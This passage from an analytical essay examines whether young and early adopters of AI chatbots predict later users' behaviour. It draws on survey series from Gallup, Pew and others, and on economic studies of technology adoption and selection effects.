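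Among school pupils, 56 percent used AI weekly, compared with 48 percent of Gen Z adults. This could be an age effect, since pupils have homework, or a cohort effect. Pupils whose parents used AI often were also much more likely to use it themselves, which fits poorly with the idea that young people teach their elders to use it. Parents may be passing the habit on to their children, or the whole household may tend to adopt new technology early.

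### Whether everyone else kept growing

Gallup contrasted Gen Z's flat figures with the rising share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. But hours at work and weekly use in daily life are different measures, and one can rise without the other. Gallup's employee surveys, of about 23,000 people each, offer a closer comparison. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reported that 19 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2025. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) put the figure at 28 percent in February 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it at 32 percent in August, when 16 percent used AI at work every day, double the share of the spring before.

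The other long series comes from an online survey of working-age Americans that Bick, Blandin and Deming run. The share using generative AI for any purpose rose in every quarter from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). The share using it for work rose in every quarter but one (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

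| Group and measure | First half of 2025 | Early 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 14–29, at least weekly in daily life | 47% | 51% | no survey |
| Employees, at least a few times a week at work | 19% | 28% | 32% |
| Aged 18–64, any use | 51.9% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| Employed people aged 18–64, any use for work | 35.1% | 43.4% | 40.5% |

Until its last figure, the table seems to show use levelling off among the leaders while others caught up. The newest results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* show that use for work fell from 45.2 percent in May 2026 to 40.5 percent in August. Overall use fell by one percentage point, and the share of work hours spent using generative AI fell to 5.3 percent, from the 6.3 percent that Nordqvist (2026) reported for May in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*.

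The fall is hard to explain. The nine surveys so far have covered more than 40,000 people, or roughly 4,500 each, and chance would seldom move a figure by nearly 5 points in samples of that size. Summer holidays are an unlikely cause, since use for work rose between May and August the year before. Gallup also found more employees using AI in August 2026 than in February. One odd quarter in one series doesn't outweigh the other evidence, but it is some evidence against forecasts that assumed steady growth. The share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent in August 2025. It would have reached about 7.8 percent in August 2026 if it had kept rising in a straight line, and almost 9 percent at a constant growth rate, but it was lower than a year earlier. To reach the 18 percent that Tetlock and Karger's experts expected in 2030, it would now have to rise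 by about 3 points a year, faster than it did between November 2024 and August 2025.

### The same question at every age

Unlike these series, a Pew Research Center survey compares young and older people on the same question. For *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026, drawn from a panel that Pew maintains to represent all American adults.

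| Age | Chatbot users, 2024 | Chatbot users, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Have used one for emotional support or advice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 20% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 13% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 4% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 2% |

Adults under 30 continued to take up chatbots, but use in the next age group rose by almost twice as many percentage points and has nearly caught up. The two groups are about equally likely to use chatbots daily, and those with jobs are about equally likely to use them for work (41 and 43 percent). Gottfried and colleagues also found that ChatGPT use had risen slightly over the past year in every age group except the youngest.

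Growth among the under-30s slowed partly because fewer of them were left to start using chatbots. In 2024, 45 percent of them were not yet users. Use rose 11 points by 2026, so about a quarter of those non-users, net, had started. The equivalent share was about a third among people aged 30 to 49 and about a quarter among those aged 50 to 64.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Chicago, also describes the age gap as narrowing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who used AI weekly for personal purposes doubled between April and August 2025, during the year when Gallup's figures were flat. The polls in this series are small, though. One from November 2025 had 1,090 adults of all ages, so a result for the under-30s probably depends on a couple of hundred people.

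This supports the forecast's third premise, that use spreads to most other people, well up to the age of 50 and reasonably well up to 65. It gives less support to the idea that young people are far ahead. People aged 25 open a chatbot no more often than 40-year-olds do, so a forecaster can't use them to predict how often 40-year-olds will open one in a few years.

Differences among people who do the same job are also a problem for premise three. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at work as "widespread but shallow". Some workers in almost every occupation use AI, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who do them use it. If AI suits a task well enough for one accountant, it presumably does for another, so those who don't use it must have other reasons, which may or may not fade.

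### What counts as using AI

Differences in what surveys ask can change the results enough to make AI use appear to level off when it hasn't. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. They found that 63.5 percent had ever used generative AI, 51.8 percent had ever used it for work, and 37.4 percent had used it for work in the past week. The 26-point gap between the first and last figures, from the same people in the same month, is larger than any of the yearly changes in the tables above.

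Differences between polling organisations can be harder to explain. In February 2026, Pew found that 49 percent of American adults ever used chatbots. In the same month Edison Research (2026), polling about 1,000 adults, found that 52 percent had used an AI platform in the past week, which should be a smaller group. Edison's figure rose to 65 percent in May, which PPC Land (2026) reported as 36 million new users in three months. Yet Bick and colleagues found that the share using AI at any frequency rose by only 4 points between February and May, to 62 percent. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman (2026) reports a poll in which the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August, although Pew had already counted 24 percent as daily users in February.

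The word "AI" probably accounts for some of this. Pew found that 72 percent of adults under 30 read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which is more than use chatbots. Whether someone who reads a summary every morning "uses AI daily" depends on how the question explains the term and how the respondent understands it. Results also depend on whom the pollster asks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares an adoption rate of about 18 percent among firms with one of about 41 percent among workers, both for late 2025.

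*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) drew on face-to-face interviews with some 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Only 12 percent used generative AI for their job, and national figures ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter. Henseke checked the answers against what firms had told Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Bick and colleagues found that 33 percent of American workers used it for their job that summer. The gap between the continents is real, but the difference in survey methods probably exaggerates it, because Henseke's interviewers also reached people who would never join an online panel and are unlikely to be heavy users of chatbots. A single round of interviews also can't show whether use has levelled off in the leading European countries.

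Such figures are safest to compare within a single survey series, though changes in wording can distort even those comparisons. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would have counted as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new. Pew's table therefore probably understates growth, perhaps most among the young, since more of them had tried a chatbot by 2024.

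Wording also complicates the Gallup comparison, since Gallup asked Gen Z about "daily life" and employees about their jobs. A 26-year-old who had started using AI only at work might reasonably have reported no change in daily life. But wording can't explain everything, because Pew asked people of every age the same questions in its 2026 survey and found that those in their thirties and forties had caught up with younger people on daily use. Adoption has most likely slowed among the young and continued among older people, and two surveys a year apart are probably not enough to show a plateau.

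Even if frequency of use levels off, the amount of work people hand over to AI could still change. If a student who asks AI one question every morning starts having an agent do the week's coursework, Gallup's figures won't change.

The Korean survey gives reason to doubt that the American catch-up is a general rule. Among workers with similar jobs, education and income, Suh and Oh found that those in their twenties were about 32 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those in their fifties. The lead over workers in their fifties shrank steadily with age, to 14 points for those in their forties, which is still larger than the gap between the two youngest American groups.

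### Using it and disliking it

While use among the young held steady or rose, their opinion of AI fell sharply. In Gallup's surveys of Gen Z, the share who said AI made them feel excited fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27 to 18 percent. The share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent, while the share who felt anxious stayed at around four in ten. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger, which was strongest among the oldest members of Gen Z.

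Other polls show the same shift. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that 47 percent of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. Among adults of all ages the figure was 39 percent, about the same as in 2023, so older people's pessimism is partly a return to an earlier level. In the same survey, the share of young adults who do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent.

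Pew has asked since 2021 whether the spread of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that 39 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2024, the lowest share of any age group. By June 2026, when Pew polled 3,488 adults, that share had risen to 55 percent. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 to 47 percent over the same two years. A forecaster who treated the young as a preview of everyone else in 2024 would have correctly expected people aged 50 to 64 to become less concerned, but would have missed the rise in concern among the young.

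The polling for a widely reported survey led by researchers at the Wharton School ended in October 2025, though Rogelberg's Fortune article about it, *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, appeared in November 2026. Of nearly 2,500 adults aged 18 to 28, 79 percent thought AI makes people lazier and 62 percent worried that it makes them less smart. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the research, still called young people "a way of looking towards the future of work", because much that begins with them ends up in the mainstream. He didn't say whether their misgivings about AI would also spread.

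People who use AI despite disliking it could be dependent on it or on their way to giving it up. Surveys give some help in deciding which, and they show that the young people who use AI and those who dislike it are mostly different people. In Gallup's survey, 59 percent of Gen Z non-users said AI made them angry, compared with 18 percent of daily users. Daily users are 22 percent of the generation, so only about 4 percent of Gen Z both use AI every day and feel angry about it. Angry non-users make up about 11 percent. The headline finding that young people use AI more than they like it comes largely from averaging these two groups together.

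Excitement among daily users fell by 18 points in a year, to 44 percent, and hopefulness fell by 11 points, while anger and anxiety stayed about the same. This looks like the novelty wearing off as people get used to the tool. They may still be content with it, just as many people are content with spreadsheets without being excited about them.

People can depend on a technology without liking it, and young people report pressures that would make it hard to stop using AI. Of the pupils Gallup surveyed, 52 percent expected to need AI for further study after leaving school, up from 47 percent, and Hrynowski read pupils' steady use as "reticent acceptance" that the technology is here to stay. But this pressure comes from schools and employers, and could disappear if they changed their minds. Middlebury students expected to use AI far less under an explicit ban, though Rogelberg describes young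 workers who use it even after their bosses tell them not to.

The case that young people will come to reject AI is weaker so far. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew's measure of concern among the under-30s rose by 16 points and their use of chatbots rose by 11, so a forecast that growing concern would drive them away would have been wrong. People's opinions about AI's effect on society are also only loosely connected to whether they use it themselves. The Bentley question concerns the harm AI does in general, and someone can think it will wreck the job market and still have it check an application letter. Dislike might matter more among people who haven't started using AI. If 59 percent of young non-users are angry about it, the 19 percent share of Gen Z that never uses it might not shrink much, and use in that generation would level off closer to 80 percent than to 100.

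### What young people say about stopping

The most alarming version of the first premise needs evidence that people have tried to stop using AI and failed, which none of the figures so far provides. In November 2026, *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can’t* (2026) appeared to supply it, reporting a survey by Fizz, a social app for American college students. The survey found that 55.7 percent of respondents would permanently ban AI if they could. Among those who use AI several times a day, 67.6 percent said schoolwork would become much harder without it, 39.7 percent said the same of day-to-day life, and 45.2 percent had asked it how to reply to a text message.

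Despite the title, Fizz published no figure for students who had tried to quit. Heavy users reported that they would miss AI. That answer could come from someone who relies on AI as others rely on glasses, or from a student who has forgotten how to write an essay, and the question doesn't distinguish between them. Fizz emphasizes the contrast with students who never use AI, only 4.4 percent of whom expected schoolwork to get much harder without it, but people can hardly lose by the absence of something they don't use. The announcement also describes heavy users as becoming more reliant, which a single poll can't show.

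Supporting a ban on AI is different from wanting to quit, because a ban would take AI away from everyone. A student who uses it mainly because classmates do might vote for a ban and still refuse to give it up alone. Among the heavy users, 46.7 percent said they felt significant pressure to use AI for fear of falling behind in the job market. If that pressure is what keeps them using it, their situation is closer to lock-in than to compulsion, because other people's use makes it hard for them to stop. Only about one in five of the heaviest users would ban AI, so here too the hostility comes mostly from people who use it less.

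Gallup's figures deserve far more trust than Fizz's, even though 5,282 students answered Fizz's last question, more than three times as many people as Gallup had in its Gen Z survey. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so people in the population have a known chance of being invited, and Gallup can estimate how far its results are likely to be from the truth. It then weights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who tend not to reply. Fizz polled users of its own app who chose to answer, and it mentions no random selection or weighting. Students who use Fizz may differ from students who don't, and those who answered a poll about AI probably had stronger feelings about it than those who scrolled past.

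A bigger sample doesn't fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students who want a ban are twice as likely to finish the poll as students who don't. If 39 percent of all students wanted a ban, the poll would show about 56 percent, even with ten times as many respondents. Something similar may have happened here, since nearly half of the 9,727 students who answered Fizz's first question had dropped out by the end, and those who stayed are likely the ones who cared most. Fizz also has a business interest in attention for the poll, since the announcement invites brands to put questions to its users.

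The Fizz poll has some value because it covered topics that the national surveys did not, and patterns within it, such as heavier users being less hostile, agree with Gallup's better sample. But the 56 percent who would ban AI is a share of Fizz's respondents, not of college students in general. To estimate how many students feel stuck with AI, forecasters need someone to ask a random sample, and preferably to ask whether they have ever tried to do without it.

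### Companions

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries online (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third said they had used AI as a companion, the heaviest kind of personal reliance, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Pew found that only 7 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 ever use chatbots for companionship. Different ages and countries could explain part of this nearly fivefold gap, but its size suggests that many people who say in one survey that they have used AI as a companion would not say in another that they use chatbots "for companionship".

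Young people who used AI this way tended to be lonelier. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. The 2023 survey of Chinese adolescents points towards the first explanation. Few of the young people in Gallup's study seem to have replaced their friends with AI. Around 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries the most common rating for an AI companion was middling.

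The study also casts doubt on the assumption that young Americans are the ones to watch. In the United States, Britain and Canada, only about 20 percent of the young people surveyed used AI daily, the lowest level of interest among the 16 countries, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. About 35 percent used it daily in Japan and Italy, and almost 40 percent in Brazil. The forecast is based mostly on American students, including Altman's and those at Middlebury.

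## Whether later adopters resemble the first ones

The forecast's fourth premise is that people who take up AI later will use it as the first users did. The best argument for this comes from Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, who noticed that some customers run into a problem years before everyone else and build their own solution. He argued that manufacturers could learn what most people will want by studying these customers.

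### Lead users

Von Hippel calls these customers lead users. *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (Urban and von Hippel, 1988) defines them as customers who have a need now that will become general in the market months or years later, and who stand to gain a lot from meeting it. People who have lived with a need can describe it accurately, and people who expect a large gain put work into a solution, so a manufacturer who finds them may get a working prototype as well as a description of the need.

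Urban and von Hippel tried the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold the chips in electronic products. Engineers were packing more components onto each board over time, so firms that already made the densest boards probably had needs that other firms would have later. Of 136 users who answered a questionnaire, 38 formed a distinct group that made denser boards and was less satisfied with the software on sale. In that group, 87 percent had built their own system, compared with 1 percent of the rest.

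Experts from five such firms then designed the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them already had working. About 60 users compared a one-page description of this design with their current system, the best system on the market and a system for laying out curved boards. Of these users, 79 percent chose the lead users' design first. On average, they put their chance of buying it at 52 percent, compared with 20 percent for the best system on the market, and they preferred it even at twice the price.

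Ordinary users agreed with lead users, which is the result that matters most for the fourth premise. The design was the first choice of 81 percent of ordinary users and 92 percent of lead users, and both groups seemed to care about the same qualities in a system. But only 17 lead users took part in this comparison, so it could have missed all but large differences. Also, nobody had to pay for anything.

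The curved-board system also came from a lead user, but fewer than 7 percent of users ranked it first. It met its inventor's need, but few other firms wanted oddly shaped boards. Urban and von Hippel had chosen the trend towards denser boards after talking to expert engineers, and they admit that this step depends on the analyst's judgement. A forecaster therefore has to predict where the market is going before deciding whose needs are ahead of it.

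*Application* (von Hippel, 2005) describes a later study, by a team that included von Hippel, that compared product ideas from lead users with ideas from ordinary market research at the American manufacturer 3M. Five divisions had funded five lead-user ideas and 42 ideas from the company's usual methods. Forecast sales in the fifth year averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the others. All five lead-user ideas were the basis for major new product lines, compared with only one of the 42.

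Those are sales forecasts, although the researchers cut them all by a quarter because 3M's forecasts had sometimes been too high. Five ideas is also a very small sample, and 3M had not randomly assigned projects to the two methods. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016) observe in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method* that many researchers had cited the study but apparently none had thoroughly re-examined it.

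At best, the method predicts which products people will want, but the fourth premise requires more than that. One of von Hippel's examples is antilock brakes. Aircraft needed them first, because planes are much heavier than cars and land at higher speeds, and carmakers later adapted them. Drivers got a version of the pilots' brakes, but nobody could have predicted how people drive from how pilots land planes.

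### Whether students are lead users

Students stand to gain a lot, since a chatbot can save them an evening's work on an essay. It is less clear whether other people will come to share their needs. Some of these needs are common in later life, such as making sense of a difficult text or writing a tactful email to somebody important. But most people never have to write another graded essay after college.

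Altman's Uber driver is not a lead user either, for a different reason. He could not afford a lawyer, but small businesses have had that problem for generations, so he did not have the need before others did. He may be a better guide to later adopters than the student, because they will be solving the same problem he was.

Von Hippel's lead users also build prototypes before any company sells an equivalent, whereas students took up a chatbot that OpenAI had already built. Students who connect it to their files and save elaborate prompts are doing a little building of their own, which Urban and von Hippel would count as a sign that they expect to benefit.

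Urban and von Hippel also considered what to conclude when lead users like a product and other people do not. Either the others will like it once their needs change, or it will only ever suit lead users, and the two cases look much the same at first. For example, young Americans are far more likely than older ones to have asked a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which fits both possibilities.

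A product's appeal will probably widen if other people like it better the more expertise they have, but if lead users disagree among themselves, it may suit only some of them. The gap between science and literature majors at Middlebury looks like this kind of disagreement, which is a reason to doubt that students share one way of using AI that everyone else could adopt.

### Those with most to gain go first

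Even people with the same kind of need differ in how much they gain from meeting it. Those who gain most have the strongest reason to start early, when a tool is still expensive or awkward to use. Economists call this selection on gains.

Suppose a tool would save people from 0 to 10 hours a week, with the population spread evenly over that range. The price of the tool and the trouble of learning it are together equivalent to some number of hours a week, which is the same for everyone. People adopt the tool when it would save them more hours than that, and this threshold falls over time.

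| Weekly cost | Newcomers' benefit | Newcomers as share of population | Newcomers' average | Average of all users so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 to 10 hours | 20% | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | 40% | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | 30% | 2.5 hours | 5.5 hours |

A forecaster who assumed that everyone else would behave like the first users would expect an average of 9 hours. The final average is 5.5 hours, so the forecast is almost two thirds too high, even though the forecaster measured the first users correctly and their behaviour never changed.

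The error grows if a few people gain enormously and most gain little. If the average person would save 2 hours a week and larger savings are increasingly rare (an exponential distribution), then with the same costs, the first wave would save 10 hours on average, and the average would eventually fall to 3. ChatGPT's voice mode may be closer to this case, since even among its heaviest users, a small minority accounted for much of the emotional use.

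Early and late users differ even more in what they would lose without the tool. At the end, using it takes everyone an hour a week, so people in the first wave would each lose 8 hours a week without it and people in the last wave 1.5. This is only the time they would lose, and they may still have the skills to do the work themselves. But people who save more time have usually handed over more of their work.

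A better product can reverse the result. Suppose that by the time the cost has fallen to one hour, improvements have doubled everyone's benefit. People then gain from 0 to 20 hours, everyone who gains more than one hour adopts, and the average user gains 10.5, so the forecast of 9 is too low. If benefits had grown by 70 percent instead, the improvement would have offset the selection effect and the forecast would have been right. Chatbots may well have improved by more than that for programmers since 2022, but an improvement that large is harder to believe for people who want help deciding what to cook.

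Learning can have the same effect. If people found another hour's worth of uses with each year of practice, the average user in the table would pass 9 hours after three and a half years. People also learn from earlier adopters, as the later Iowa farmers seem to have done.

### Maize in Kenya

The table assumes that everyone faces the same cost. In Kenya, where farmers' costs differed, many still did without hybrid maize seed and fertiliser decades after they became available, even though field trials had found that they raised yields and profits by 40 to 100 percent. In the United States, almost all farmers had switched.

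Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, argues that the fact that some farmers don't use hybrid seed is no puzzle, because farmers differ in what they would gain from it and what it costs them to get it. Suri used surveys that followed the same households between 1996 and 2004. At least 30 percent of households switched into or out of hybrid seed from one period to the next, which helped Suri estimate what different farmers would gain from it, including those not using it.

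In a 2009 draft of the paper, Suri reports that farmers who planted hybrid every time had high gains, while those who planted it only some of the time gained almost nothing after costs. A forecaster who assumed that occasional users would do as well as regular ones would greatly overestimate their gains, as in the worked example.

The largest gains from hybrid maize, about 150 percent before costs, would have gone to a small group of farmers who chose not to plant it because they lived far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser. If a shop opened nearby, these farmers would adopt late and gain more than the first adopters did. These estimates depend on Suri's statistical model, since no one can observe what a farmer would have harvested from seed he never planted.

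Some people may be in the same position with AI. An office clerk whose employer blocks chatbots might gain more from one than the typical student, and so might someone who struggles with official forms and has nobody to show them how to use one. Rogers observed that the people who need an innovation most tend to adopt it last. Where that is true, forecasters who study early users will underestimate how much later adopters gain.

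About 90 percent of the Kenyan households had planted hybrid maize at some point, but the share using it was no longer rising. Surveys of whether people have ever used AI could similarly fail to show that current use has stopped growing.

### Energy reports in America

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that early adopters can get better results than is typical. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied reports that the company Opower mailed to American households, comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and giving tips for saving energy. By February 2013, electric utilities had run 111 randomised trials of the reports with 8.6 million households. The households that received reports in each trial were chosen at random, so the measured savings at each site are sound.

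Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, even after adjusting for differences between the households. That error is a fifth to a third of the savings of around 2 percent cited in press reports.

Utilities in environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded to it more. Managers also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy, which had more to cut, and to add the others later. Investor-owned utilities often waited for the early results, and then got smaller savings. In an earlier experiment, researchers hung notices on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at the programme's first ten sites.

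Allcott doesn't blame the utilities, because it makes sense to start with the customers who will respond most. Early results could also understate later ones, because an organisation keen to try new programmes may already have several good ones, which leaves less for the next one to achieve.

Early adopters may also be more skilled than later ones. In the 1990s, American trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck were open only to experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues (1998), whom Allcott cites, then found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that some patients there might have done better on drugs. People who copy the habits of skilled AI users may also get worse results than those users did.

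### Reweighting

Pollsters typically correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting each group by its share of the population. Suppose that 70 percent of early AI users are under 30, compared with 20 percent of all adults, and that half of the younger users and a fifth of the older ones consult a chatbot before big decisions. The share among early users is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20, or 41 percent. After reweighting, the estimate for all adults is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20, or 26 percent. To adjust for education as well, pollsters split each age group into graduates and others and weight the four groups separately.

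The calculation assumes that a 60-year-old who took up AI early resembles the 60-year-olds who have not taken it up. Allcott calls the general version of this assumption external unconfoundedness. It requires that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the size of the effect is unrelated to whether they are in the sample.

In the worked example, reweighting by age would not help if benefits were unrelated to age, because the first wave would already have the right mix of ages and its average would stay at 9 hours.

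Reweighting can even make the estimate worse. Pew found that 66 percent of adults under 30 and 23 percent of those aged 65 and over used chatbots in 2026. Suppose that benefits range evenly from 0 to 10 hours in both groups, and that older people use chatbots less only because learning the tool takes them more effort. The younger users are then the 66 percent of their age group who would benefit most, averaging 6.7 hours, and the older users are the 23 percent of theirs who would benefit most, averaging nearly 9. Reweighting gives the older users more influence and raises the estimate, although the average benefit across all adults, users or not, is 5 hours.

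Age and education also don't show why people use AI. Two 22-year-olds can have the same degree, but one uses a chatbot because she likes new gadgets while the other needs it for a pile of job applications. In five years, they will probably use it differently from each other. Pollsters could ask people why they started, but they would still have to guess the motives of people who will start later. A World Bank blog post about an earlier version of Allcott's paper called it "notoriously difficult" to measure every characteristic that might matter. Allcott had far better data than most pollsters have about AI users, and the predictions were still too high.

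### Customers who like what others don't

People's past choices can reveal tastes that their age and education do not. The marketing writer Geoffrey Moore argued in 1991 that technology products often fail because the enthusiasts who buy them first are less averse to risk than the mainstream market. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that new products in ordinary shops were more likely to fail when certain customers bought them.

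Anderson and colleagues had records of more than ten million purchases that about 128,000 customers made with loyalty cards at an American convenience store chain between 2003 and 2005. These customers bought 8,809 newly introduced products, of which only 40 percent lasted three years. For products introduced in the first months, they calculated what share of each customer's new-product purchases had later failed. They then tested whether the same customers' purchases during a product's first 15 weeks could predict which of about 2,900 later products would fail.

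High sales were a good sign on average, but it mattered who was buying. Among customers with the worst records, who had seen more than two thirds of the new products they bought flop, each extra purchase was associated with a 2.6 percentage point drop in a product's chance of survival, while each extra purchase by customers with the best records was associated with a rise of 1.1 points. With total sales held constant, the predicted chance of survival was about 31 percent lower when customers with poor records accounted for half of the sales instead of a quarter. It was 56 percent lower when the researchers identified these customers by the flops they had bought at least three times.

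Anderson and colleagues use the term "harbingers" for customers whose early purchases of a new product signal that it will fail. People who bought Diet Crystal Pepsi were more likely to have bought Frito Lay Lemonade, and both products failed. Harbingers also bought more of the existing products that few other people buy, so the most likely explanation is that they have unusual tastes. The researchers contrast them with von Hippel's lead users, whose enthusiasm for a product suggests it will succeed.

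The effect is real but improves forecasts only modestly. Predicting that every product would fail was right 54 percent of the time. Taking account of total sales raised this to 55 percent, and taking account of who had bought the product raised it to 61 percent. The study also covers only one retailer, which sold things like shampoo and biscuits at around $4 an item, and people rarely choose biscuits based on what their friends buy.

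Most working-age Americans have used a chatbot, so such a test can no longer predict whether chatbots will fail. It is more relevant to particular habits, such as having an AI companion or asking a chatbot before every decision. In the shop data, repeat purchases by customers with poor records were the strongest sign that a product would fail. A forecaster would normally take daily use by the first people with AI companions as a good sign, but if those people had also been keen on earlier products that never caught on, it would be a reason to expect fewer others to follow them.

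### Being first

Some early adopters enjoy a technology partly because other people don't have it yet. An experiment at MIT shows what can happen when they lose that advantage. In October 2014, a student club offered all 4,494 undergraduates $100 each in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. *Seeding the S-Curve* (Catalini and Tucker, 2016) treated the first 777 students to join the waiting list, a quarter of the total, as natural early adopters. These students were more likely to be top programmers or to have released a phone app.

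Half of the students, chosen at random, received their Bitcoin two weeks after the others, without explanation. Catalini and Tucker counted how many exchanged it for dollars within two weeks of getting it. Among natural early adopters, 18.3 percent of those who received it late cashed out, compared with 10.8 percent of those who received it on time. Among the remaining students, the delay made almost no difference (9.6 percent compared with 9.8 percent).

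Catalini and Tucker think the delay threatened these students' sense of themselves as people who try things first. The effect was strongest in small dorms, where they would easily notice that others had gone first, and there was little sign of it among students living off campus. A shortage of cash doesn't explain the effect, since it was at least as strong among students with a credit card or a paid internship. The early adopters also didn't sell at better prices than anyone else.

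In dorms where the researchers had delayed a larger share of the natural early adopters, more of the other students gave up their Bitcoin over the following months. By the end, students in those dorms were 45 percent less active, judging by how many added money to their digital wallets. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it compares a limited number of dorms.

The experiment supports the fourth premise in one respect, because natural early adopters who got their Bitcoin on time kept it about as often as other students did. But most students who keep a free $100 in Bitcoin are not using it for anything, so the two groups could keep it at similar rates and still behave very differently.

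The result suggests that the enthusiasm of people who adopt early by taste comes partly from being first, a pleasure that later users can't have. Those who took up ChatGPT in its first weeks to be ahead of their friends may lose interest now that their parents use it, and the friends who learned it from them may drift away too. Students with an essay due have less reason to care who else has a chatbot. Bitcoin also had few everyday uses in 2014, and people who find a tool useful each week are less likely to drop it because they weren't the first to have it.

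## How chatbot use changed as the user base grew

Companies that run chatbots can test the fourth premise more directly than a shop or a Bitcoin experiment can, because their records show when each person signed up and what that person has typed since. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which Deming worked on, is the largest study of such records. It examined messages on ChatGPT's free and paid personal plans from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 to the summer of 2025.

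### A million conversations that nobody read

The researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed names and other personal details. A language model then labelled each message by topic, by whether it seemed part of someone's paid work, and by whether the user wanted an answer, a finished piece of work, or just to express something. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" makes no sense alone. Its instructions were to count "rewrite this HR complaint" as work, but not "does ice reduce pimples?"

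To check the labels, the team compared them with people's judgements of a public set of chatbot conversations, and the two mostly agreed. Some messages have no right label, such as a teacher's request for a quiz that could be for a class or a birthday party. But labels from a model that makes the same mistakes every month can still show a trend.

The labels start in May 2024. The records for 2023 include how many messages people sent but not what the messages were for, so claims about what the first users did with ChatGPT still rest on surveys, search data and stories like Altman's about finals and papers.

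### The newcomers

In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80 percent of active users whose first names the researchers could classify had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the figure was 48 percent. Users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from users who had given their age.

Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1,911 million.

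The obvious explanation is that the early users were professionals and programmers, and that later users asked about things like recipes and pimples. The totals fit this explanation. Suppose the people using ChatGPT in June 2024 had kept sending 451 million messages a day, 53 percent of them unrelated to work. Newcomers would then have sent the other 2,176 million of the later daily total of 2,627 million. If 77 percent of the newcomers' messages were unrelated to work, the overall share would come to about the 73 percent that Chatterji and colleagues found.

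### The early users changed too

The non-work share of messages rose mainly because existing users changed what they used the chatbot for. Chatterji and colleagues looked separately at people who had joined by June 2024, and the non-work share of their messages stayed very close to the share for all users throughout the following year, so it must have risen by nearly as much. People who joined later sent a higher share of non-work messages, but this contributed much less to the overall rise.

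In June 2024, 53 percent of existing users' messages were unrelated to work. A forecaster who expected everyone to use chatbots the same way in 2025 would have underestimated that share by 20 points, mostly because the existing users' own habits changed. By 2025 their habits closely matched those of users overall, but that was too late to help with the forecast. Newcomers were a better guide on this measure, because they started with a higher share of non-work messages and the older users were moving in that direction.

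Early adopters' message counts were also misleading. The first group to sign up for ChatGPT sent somewhat fewer messages over the course of 2023, so at the end of that year they would have seemed to be losing interest. Their use began growing again in late 2024, and by 2025 it was higher than ever.

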